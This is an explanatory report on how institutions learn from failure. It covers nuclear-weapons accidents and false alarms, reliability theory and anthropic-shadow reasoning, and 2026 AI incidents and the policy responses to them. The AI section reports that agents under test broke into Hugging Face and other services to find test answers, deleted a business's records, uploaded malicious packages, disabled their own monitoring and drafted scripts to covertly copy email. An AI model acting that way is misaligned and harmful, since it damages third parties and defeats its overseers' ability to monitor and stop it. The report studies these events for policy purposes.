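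Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, analysed the accident eight years later. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) explains that the bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one did not work in the air and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role in the B-52". The crash was public at once, but his memo came out only in 2013. Jones wrote it to correct a popular account of the accident. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, notes that he found major errors in that account but still thought the bomb had come close to exploding.

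On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. The Pentagon then ended the flights, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The crashes were not the only reason. By then the United States had about 1,000 long-range missiles in underground silos, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already wanted to cut the flights to save money. The Greenland crash helped an existing proposal go through, much as the WorldCom scandal did for accounting reform.

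### Locks, switches and second keys

Some of the most important controls on nuclear weapons came before any failure of the kind they prevent. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, recalled a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding bombers that foreign pilots would fly. Nobody had stolen or misused a bomb, but Sandia developed a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

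Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre normally has to do the same. The rule covers everyone except the president, who can order a launch alone.

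In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or crash be no more than one in a million. Sandia's engineers met this requirement with two kinds of component. A strong link is a switch that closes only on an unusual signal that damaged wiring is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the weapon cannot detonate without, and it fails early in a fire, before the strong link can fail. These components entered service in 1977, but in 1990 only slightly more than half of American weapons had them.

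Designers had earlier adopted a rule that a bomb must not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive detonates at a single point. The crashes at Palomares and Thule tested that rule. The conventional explosive went off in two of the bombs at Palomares and all four at Thule, scattering plutonium over farmland and sea ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Accidents alone could never confirm the one-in-a-million standard. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If all 32 had carried the same risk, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 9% per accident, which is about 90,000 times the standard. Engineers therefore have to test the components and multiply their failure rates. If three devices each fail one time in 100, and their failures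 are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. The failures were not independent at Goldsboro, where one event disabled two devices, just as a large wave can disable both of a reactor's generators.

A control can also exist only on paper. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force left the missiles' unlock code set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies it. If Blair was right, no failure exposed the practice.

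### False alarms

Ending the airborne patrols made crashes with nuclear weapons less likely, but it made bombers more dependent on warning of an attack. According to a declassified 1980 background note published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, warning had become good enough for bombers to take off in time. Crews therefore had to react quickly to warnings, including false ones.

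In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate how officers checked warnings of a missile attack. Satellites look for the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then track the missile, so two physical signals have to agree. If something looks wrong, duty officers hold a telephone conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats. A more serious conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took place four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. No one had yet called the last type, which brings in the president.

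On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers called off the alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

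Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was within a minute of phoning Carter about a reported attack by 2,200 missiles when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association places it in June 1980.

On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into NORAD messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, but it could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. Engineers then changed the routine messages so they no longer looked like attack reports, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending.

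Hart and Goldwater concluded that during the false alarms of June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the error and stopped any irrevocable step. Congress's auditors, the GAO, told a House committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the same alarms. Repairing the faulty chip, the testing procedures and the test facilities had cost over $16 million, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events had not stopped. Which of the two judgements an institution adopts affects how much it changes.

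The Soviet Union had a false alarm of its own on 26 September 1983, when satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably set off their sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log. The alarm came weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes an American intelligence review of 1990, which found that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year.

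### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

Social scientists disagree about whether any organisation can run such a system safely for long. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's deck even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a philosopher's post on the blog Understanding Society, lists the theorists' recommendations, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to the problem, a strong safety culture and learning from near misses. They also recommend simulating and imagining failures, which matters most where a real failure would be intolerable.

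The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after Three Mile Island, that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interactions, which let small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Good management makes accidents in such systems rarer but cannot eliminate them. Safety devices can also cause accidents, because they add complexity.

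The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces were a favourable case for high-reliability theory because they had generous budgets, strict discipline and no catastrophe. If that theory were right, formerly secret archives should have contained few close calls.

There were many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In California the Air Force put nuclear warheads on missiles at a base, then went ahead with a scheduled test launch of another long-range missile there. On 28 October radar operators in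 New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they learned of the mistake only when nothing exploded.

Test data caused another alarm 17 years later, in November 1979, which supports Sagan's claim that these organisations learned poorly. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of the research, he blamed parochial interests, meaning that people protect their own units and careers. He also argued that backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so that a single cause can disable several of them.

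His most striking example is the bomber that crashed at Thule. It was circling there to watch a missile-warning radar, so that headquarters could tell a broken telephone line from a Soviet attack. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it expected to in an attack. An explosion of one of the bomber's bombs would have seemed to confirm the attack, so the backup meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused a convincing one.

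Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that none of these events led to war, so the layers of protection held. La Porte said he had never claimed that accidents were impossible, only that some organisations did much better than Perrow's theory would predict. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, considered the high-reliability findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

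A near miss fits either theory. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much margin was left each time and whether that margin was luck. Sagan's case is strongest on the question of luck, because some of the margin came from circumstances that nobody had arranged. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when there was no military crisis with Moscow, and he thinks officers might have gone further if there had been one.

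### Eighty years without an accidental war

Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the yearly risk p is constant and each year is independent, the chance of 80 years without such a war is (1 − p)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only yearly risks higher than that.

| Yearly chance of accidental war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
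|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, raises the limit only to 3.8%. The rate has surely changed over time, so the calculation gives at best a limit on its average.

Eighty years without a failure are about twice as likely at a yearly failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1945 should now consider the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. Ruling out every rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a failure.

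Nuclear power regulators have few accidents to study, so they add up the risk from precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident. To do this, they have to estimate the chance that each event would have ended in disaster. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but whether a false alarm leads to war depends on a president's decision, made within minutes in circumstances nobody can reproduce. If each of the four serious conferences of 1979 and 1980 had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, they add up to 0.04 expected wars, but at 1 in 100,000 the total is 0.00004. Nothing in the record shows which figure is closer.

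### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers and scientists think the record is even less informative than this, because nobody is left to study the worst outcomes. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the histories that no survivor could observe. In their example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 escape the catastrophe and 50 survive it. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. For events that nobody could survive, they wrote, people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history.

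Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence survival itself provides. The figure of 1 in 11 is what survivors would see if the true chance were one half. People who do not know the true chance should also consider how likely each possible value makes their survival, and long survival is evidence that the chance is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true chance.

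His argument can be applied to a war that would kill everyone. If 1,000 worlds face a 4% yearly chance of such a war and another 1,000 face a 0.1% chance, about 38 of the dangerous worlds and 923 of the safer ones remain after 80 years. The survivors could only have seen a record without such a war, yet 96% of the surviving worlds are the safer kind. Thomas makes the point with a Martian who studies the Earth and whose own existence never depended on its luck. She would take the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth have the same facts.

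Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if the outcome also affects how many people exist. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* also lists an earlier critique, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). Thomas seems right that evidence does not become weaker merely because nobody could have observed the alternative.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it seems to. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, though they list nuclear war among threats to humanity's existence. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who knew about it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one, their formula would put the true rate at most about 11% above the observed one. That correction is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 80 years of evidence.

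Careful and careless governments can therefore have the same history. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a blog post, imagines one civilisation that deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. Until an asteroid hits, both judge their policy a success. The coded locks and the two-person rule show that governments can build controls against a disaster that has never happened, and the bombs at Palomares and Thule showed that one design rule worked. The absence of accidental war cannot confirm that the controls as a whole have made it unlikely. Each further year without one shifts the odds between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 1% by less than 1%, so inspectors learn far more by testing the switches, the crews and the warning computers.

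## AI agents that breached real systems in 2026, and the response

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into another company's systems. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can carry out a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI admitted responsibility ten days after it began. Lawmakers and AI companies can study this failure, whereas no accidental nuclear war has happened for anyone to study. It should be a good failure to learn from, so the response since July is an ongoing test of scandal-driven reform.

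### Who noticed first

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a difficult cybersecurity test, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that they looked for the answers at Hugging Face and compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, traced the attack to its agents the next day and told the public on 21 July.

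The victim therefore knew about the attack before the company responsible for it did. Human intruders typically go undetected for longer than eight days, but these agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called for hearings and asked what had happened between the time Hugging Face repelled the attack and the time OpenAI noticed it.

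More victims came to light over the next two months. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agent behind the July breach had also accessed four other public services. In September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described undisclosed attacks that outside researchers had found, including attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026), though a warning does not mean the agents got in.

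Anthropic, a rival developer, had similar failures in tests where it had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet. One model downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third got into unrelated accounts before stopping. Anthropic disclosed these three cases at the end of July. In September it disclosed a fourth, in which a model had read a user's personal information.

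| What the agents reached | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Four other public services | Same incident | OpenAI disclosed it by 30 July |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |

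The table lists no government agency as the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, outside researchers found others, and the companies reported the rest. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened.

Overseers therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The figure came from OpenAI, which had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article adds that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

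Aviation protects people who report near misses so that they will keep reporting them. California instead used OpenAI's own count of incidents in a lawsuit against the company, which may make other developers less willing to keep such counts. Aviation's protection does not cover accidents or crimes, though, and it would be strange to excuse a company for breaking into other people's computers because it kept good records. A law could protect reports of harmless losses of control and leave companies liable for actual intrusions.

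Agents' failures may become harder to see as the agents improve. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable their monitoring. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems.

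The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the Hugging Face story broke in the middle of those 30 days, and people who have just read about rogue agents are more likely to report one. The rise is small enough that the extra attention could explain all of it.

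Investigators could identify within days which company's agents were responsible, but explaining why the agents behaved as they did is harder. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected, but was not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, a safety measure created a new hazard, as Perrow would have expected.

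### What was already under way

Several measures that look like reactions to the July breach began before it. Illinois was already working on SB 315, which requires outside safety auditors. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) places the bill after two 2025 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. India's central bank published draft guidance on 24 June that would require banks to be able to switch off their AI models.

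On 9 September California enacted rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* calls it the first state law of its kind. The bill was probably introduced months before the breach, since California's deadline for introducing bills falls in February. The breach may still have helped it become law, since OpenAI backed the bill at about the time the governor's office announced the signing and called for mandatory national rules on the same day.

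The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on audits and incident reports, came out two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its sponsors had published an earlier version in June. Like the accounting proposals that predated the Enron scandal, it was ready when the policy window opened. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had confirmed on 30 September that there was an investigation. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

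In June, the American government had also shown that it could use existing powers to act before any damage occurred. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards on one of them. The measure was blunt. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls within the month.

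### What the breaches prompted

The AI companies responded first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that would last until it was confident in new safeguards. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

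The companies introduced these pauses much faster than any legislature could have passed a law, and they decided for themselves when to end them. The first pause did not prevent the September incident, and the email episode came after that. Because the companies were constantly testing new models, new failures kept occurring before they had finished fixing the previous ones.

On 4 September three state legislators, including those who wrote the California and Illinois laws, called the breach a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development that outsiders could verify. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. A week later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls and called the claim that AI will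 destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Trump then signed an accord with six technology companies on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Painter wanted companies to publish more about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do.

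In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Their press release, quoted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), cites the breaches at Hugging Face and by Anthropic's models as reasons for forming it. The members plan to gather developers, officials and independent experts after an incident and brief Congress on the causes. That resembles the work of the NTSB, but a caucus has no investigators and cannot compel a company to give evidence.

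| Measure | Date | Latest known position | Under way before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Passed | Yes |
| Thune–Klobuchar Senate bill | First version 2023 | Sponsors were revising it in September | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Sponsor is rewriting it | Yes, as a June draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | In a House committee | Unclear |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | First one over, second with no end date | No |
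| California auditor law | 9 September | Enacted | Probably |
| White House accord | 29 September | Signed, voluntary | Unclear |
| Senate hearing | 30 September | Ended without agreement | No |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Open when confirmed | Yes |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | No ruling | No |
| House caucus | 19 November | 26 founding members | No |

### The resignation

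One of the strongest political reactions followed a resignation that damaged no system. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "gambling with our lives". IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that the thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, though one person can account for several views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, but said today's models pose a relatively low risk.

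The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the letter brought Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar together on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. This claim is too strong, because Thune and Klobuchar had introduced the first version in 2023, and Thune was already telling Reuters in July that the new one would deal with "catastrophic risks".

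Cruz's support is more likely to be new. He had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and after Coxon's thread he went on television to talk about legislating against the danger. But the thread came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted the July breach, so its effect is hard to separate from the breach's. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called it "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill he had introduced in July.

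### A switch for the wrong failure

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing.

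The bill might not apply to the breach it followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran may have drafted much of the bill before anyone knew how the breach had happened, because detailed revenue thresholds and fines are hard to write in two days.

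A shutdown order also works only if someone has noticed the problem. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed it on 19 July, so an official with the power to stop those agents would have had no reason to use it during the attack. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is much longer than the attack lasted. The power might matter more in a longer emergency, or if a company refused to act.

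Other proposals also address failures like July's. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, citing Hugging Face as their example, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, one of them by Hawley, that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into systems. Neither would do much about an AI system that helped someone make a weapon or caused harm without breaking into anything. Lawsuits also need a victim who knows what happened and can trace it, which was easy at Hugging Face but would be hard after a hidden intrusion.

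The FRONTIER Act is closer to SUBSAFE, because it covers a class of failures. Independent auditors would examine developers regardless of what their systems had done. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the act covers internal use, it could have applied to a model still in testing. It would also require companies to report incidents, as European Union law already does for the most capable models.

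The bill is politically vulnerable because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Lieu rejects any bill that prevents states from going further than federal rules. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is now revising it to allow stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, a danger that played no part in the July breach.

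The broadest bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban AI that exceeds human abilities and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, so its effect does not depend on how the next failure happens. Anthropic also wrote a bill, which someone leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

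### Was July a warning shot?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI proposed eight criteria for a successful one. They applied the criteria to AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and left AI systems that escape human control for later work. July's breach was a case of that kind:

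| Criterion | What it asks | The July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Is the event plausible on present knowledge? | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | Does it come before it is too late to prevent the larger danger? | Unknown |
| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | Weak |
| Sudden | Does it happen quickly enough to be felt as one moment? | Partly met |
| Unexpected | Does it surprise the people who need to change their minds? | Met for some |
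| Attributed | Do people see AI as the cause? | Met |
| Backlash | Does it turn people against further development? | Partly met |
| Response available | Is a policy ready, with people to argue for it? | Met, with rival versions |

The breach meets the attribution condition best, because OpenAI identified the agents as its own within ten days. The researchers consider attribution a serious obstacle in the case of a pandemic, since nobody may ever prove that an AI system helped to design the virus. A response to the breach was also available, because several bills were ready or nearly ready.

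The incident's main weakness as a trigger for reform is that it made little impression on the public. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", but few people outside the industry had reason to feel the same. No service they used stopped working, whereas the attack on Colonial Pipeline left drivers queuing for petrol.

The evidence on suddenness is mixed. The attack took two and a half days, but the other cases came out piecemeal between July and November. The researchers fear that people will get used to a danger that grows gradually, as they have with armed drones. If agents keep causing incidents and none does lasting harm, news of rogue AI could become as routine as news of stolen customer databases.

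Backlash is the hardest criterion to judge. In an exit poll, 56% of voters in November's congressional elections said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. But someone can object to a data centre's electricity use without having a view on rogue agents. The researchers also expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to increase demand for AI in defence, and Branch describes the industry forming new cybersecurity partnerships in response to July's events.

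The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should act without waiting for one. The response in Washington gives some support to their first conclusion. At the start of December, none of the bills written or revived since July had become law, the White House accord was not binding, and Republican leaders had said that legislation could not be rushed.

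Four and a half months is too soon to call that a failure, though. Congress took about nine months to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths, and about as long to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's first admission. Nine months from OpenAI's announcement would be April 2027. Democrats won both houses in November and will control them by then, but Trump can veto what they pass, and some Democratic committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI.

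The companies' behaviour is better evidence against the pessimists. OpenAI stopped training some of its most valuable models because of incidents that had hurt nobody, and four rival chief executives said publicly that development should slow down. A sceptic can reply that the companies chose the pauses themselves and could end them at any time.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an adequate response. People who want audits, incident reports and a power to stop dangerous models can point to a bipartisan bill containing all three. The researchers want development to halt, and Trump is unlikely to sign the only bill that comes close to that. They accept that effective control might come through many imperfect steps, but doubt there is time for them.

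## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases vary widely in how far they meet the five conditions for learning from failure. The entries below are judgements, and some are open to argument.

| Case | Survivable | Visible | Attributable | Repeated | Correctable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting | Yes | One in three | Usually | Yes | Partly |
| Commercial aviation | Yes | Yes | Usually | Near misses | Mostly |
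| Medicines | Yes | Unusual harms | Often slowly | Yes | Often late |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Cybersecurity | So far | Often not | Often not | Yes | Rarely |
| Airport security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Methods change | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful | Often secret | Partly | No war yet | Untested |
| AI agents | So far | Often late | Partly | Yes | Not yet |

Of these cases, only commercial aviation has a long record of steady improvement, with the risk of dying on a flight roughly halving every decade since the late 1960s. Survivability cannot explain the difference, because failures were survivable in nearly every other case too. Aviation's advantage is the combination of visible, attributable and repeated failures, provided near misses count as failures.

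Every other case lacks at least one of those conditions. Investigators could see and explain all three nuclear accidents, but three is a small number to learn from. Drugs injure people often, but doctors miss the injuries that look like ordinary illness. Attacks on airliners are obvious and easy to explain, but the next attacker tends to use a different method.

Most of the institutions have tried to make up for the condition they lacked, whether visible failures or survivable ones. Nuclear regulators count accident precursors, the SEC pays whistleblowers, the FDA searches health records, and security teams hunt for intruders before any alarm goes off. Aviation had the easiest task because pilots have little reason to hide mistakes when the regulator protects them, whereas intruders always have a reason to hide what they do.

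Aviation may also look exceptional because its results are the easiest to count. Nobody knows whether fraud fell after Sarbanes-Oxley, so financial regulation could have improved without anyone being able to show it. Eight cases with one clear success also cannot show which of the five conditions are necessary, because there are 32 possible combinations if each condition is simply met or not met.

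### Launches, flights and trains

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, tested the idea on a larger scale by examining whether organisations that launch rockets fail less often after earlier failures. It covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The study used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of failure change with an organisation's past record. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from past successes.

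In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA hardly investigated. The same kind of fault destroyed *Columbia* in 2003 and killed its crew of seven, and an investigative commission then recommended 29 changes. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's view that NASA responded differently because it counted *Atlantis* as a success.

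Airlines learn more from some accidents than from others. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. In a simple accident on Delta in 1995, turbulence injured a flight attendant who had not sat down when told to. In a complex one on Southwest in 1997, birds struck an engine, the pilot aborted the take-off badly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. The airline had also never trained its crews together.

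Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer. The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event predicted a rate 0.88 lower, a drop of about a fifth. The same increase in variety across an airline's events predicted a rate 1.66 lower, a drop of about two fifths. One standard deviation more past events predicted a rate only about 0.2 lower. But airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones (the correlation was 0.82), so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate.

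Haunschild and Sullivan think that an airline is more likely to look beyond the pilot when its accidents have varied causes. An executive told them about two accidents within a year, one after a pilot took off without de-icing and one after mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline saw that its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics. Pilot errors also fell after more varied accidents, which fits this explanation, though the pilots themselves may simply have learned more.

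This is consistent with the condition that failures must be attributable. Complex accidents are harder to explain, but investigators had already identified the causes of these ones, sometimes half a dozen for a single accident. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are few. They consider it uncertain what happens where causes are obscure and failures common, as in experiments with new products.

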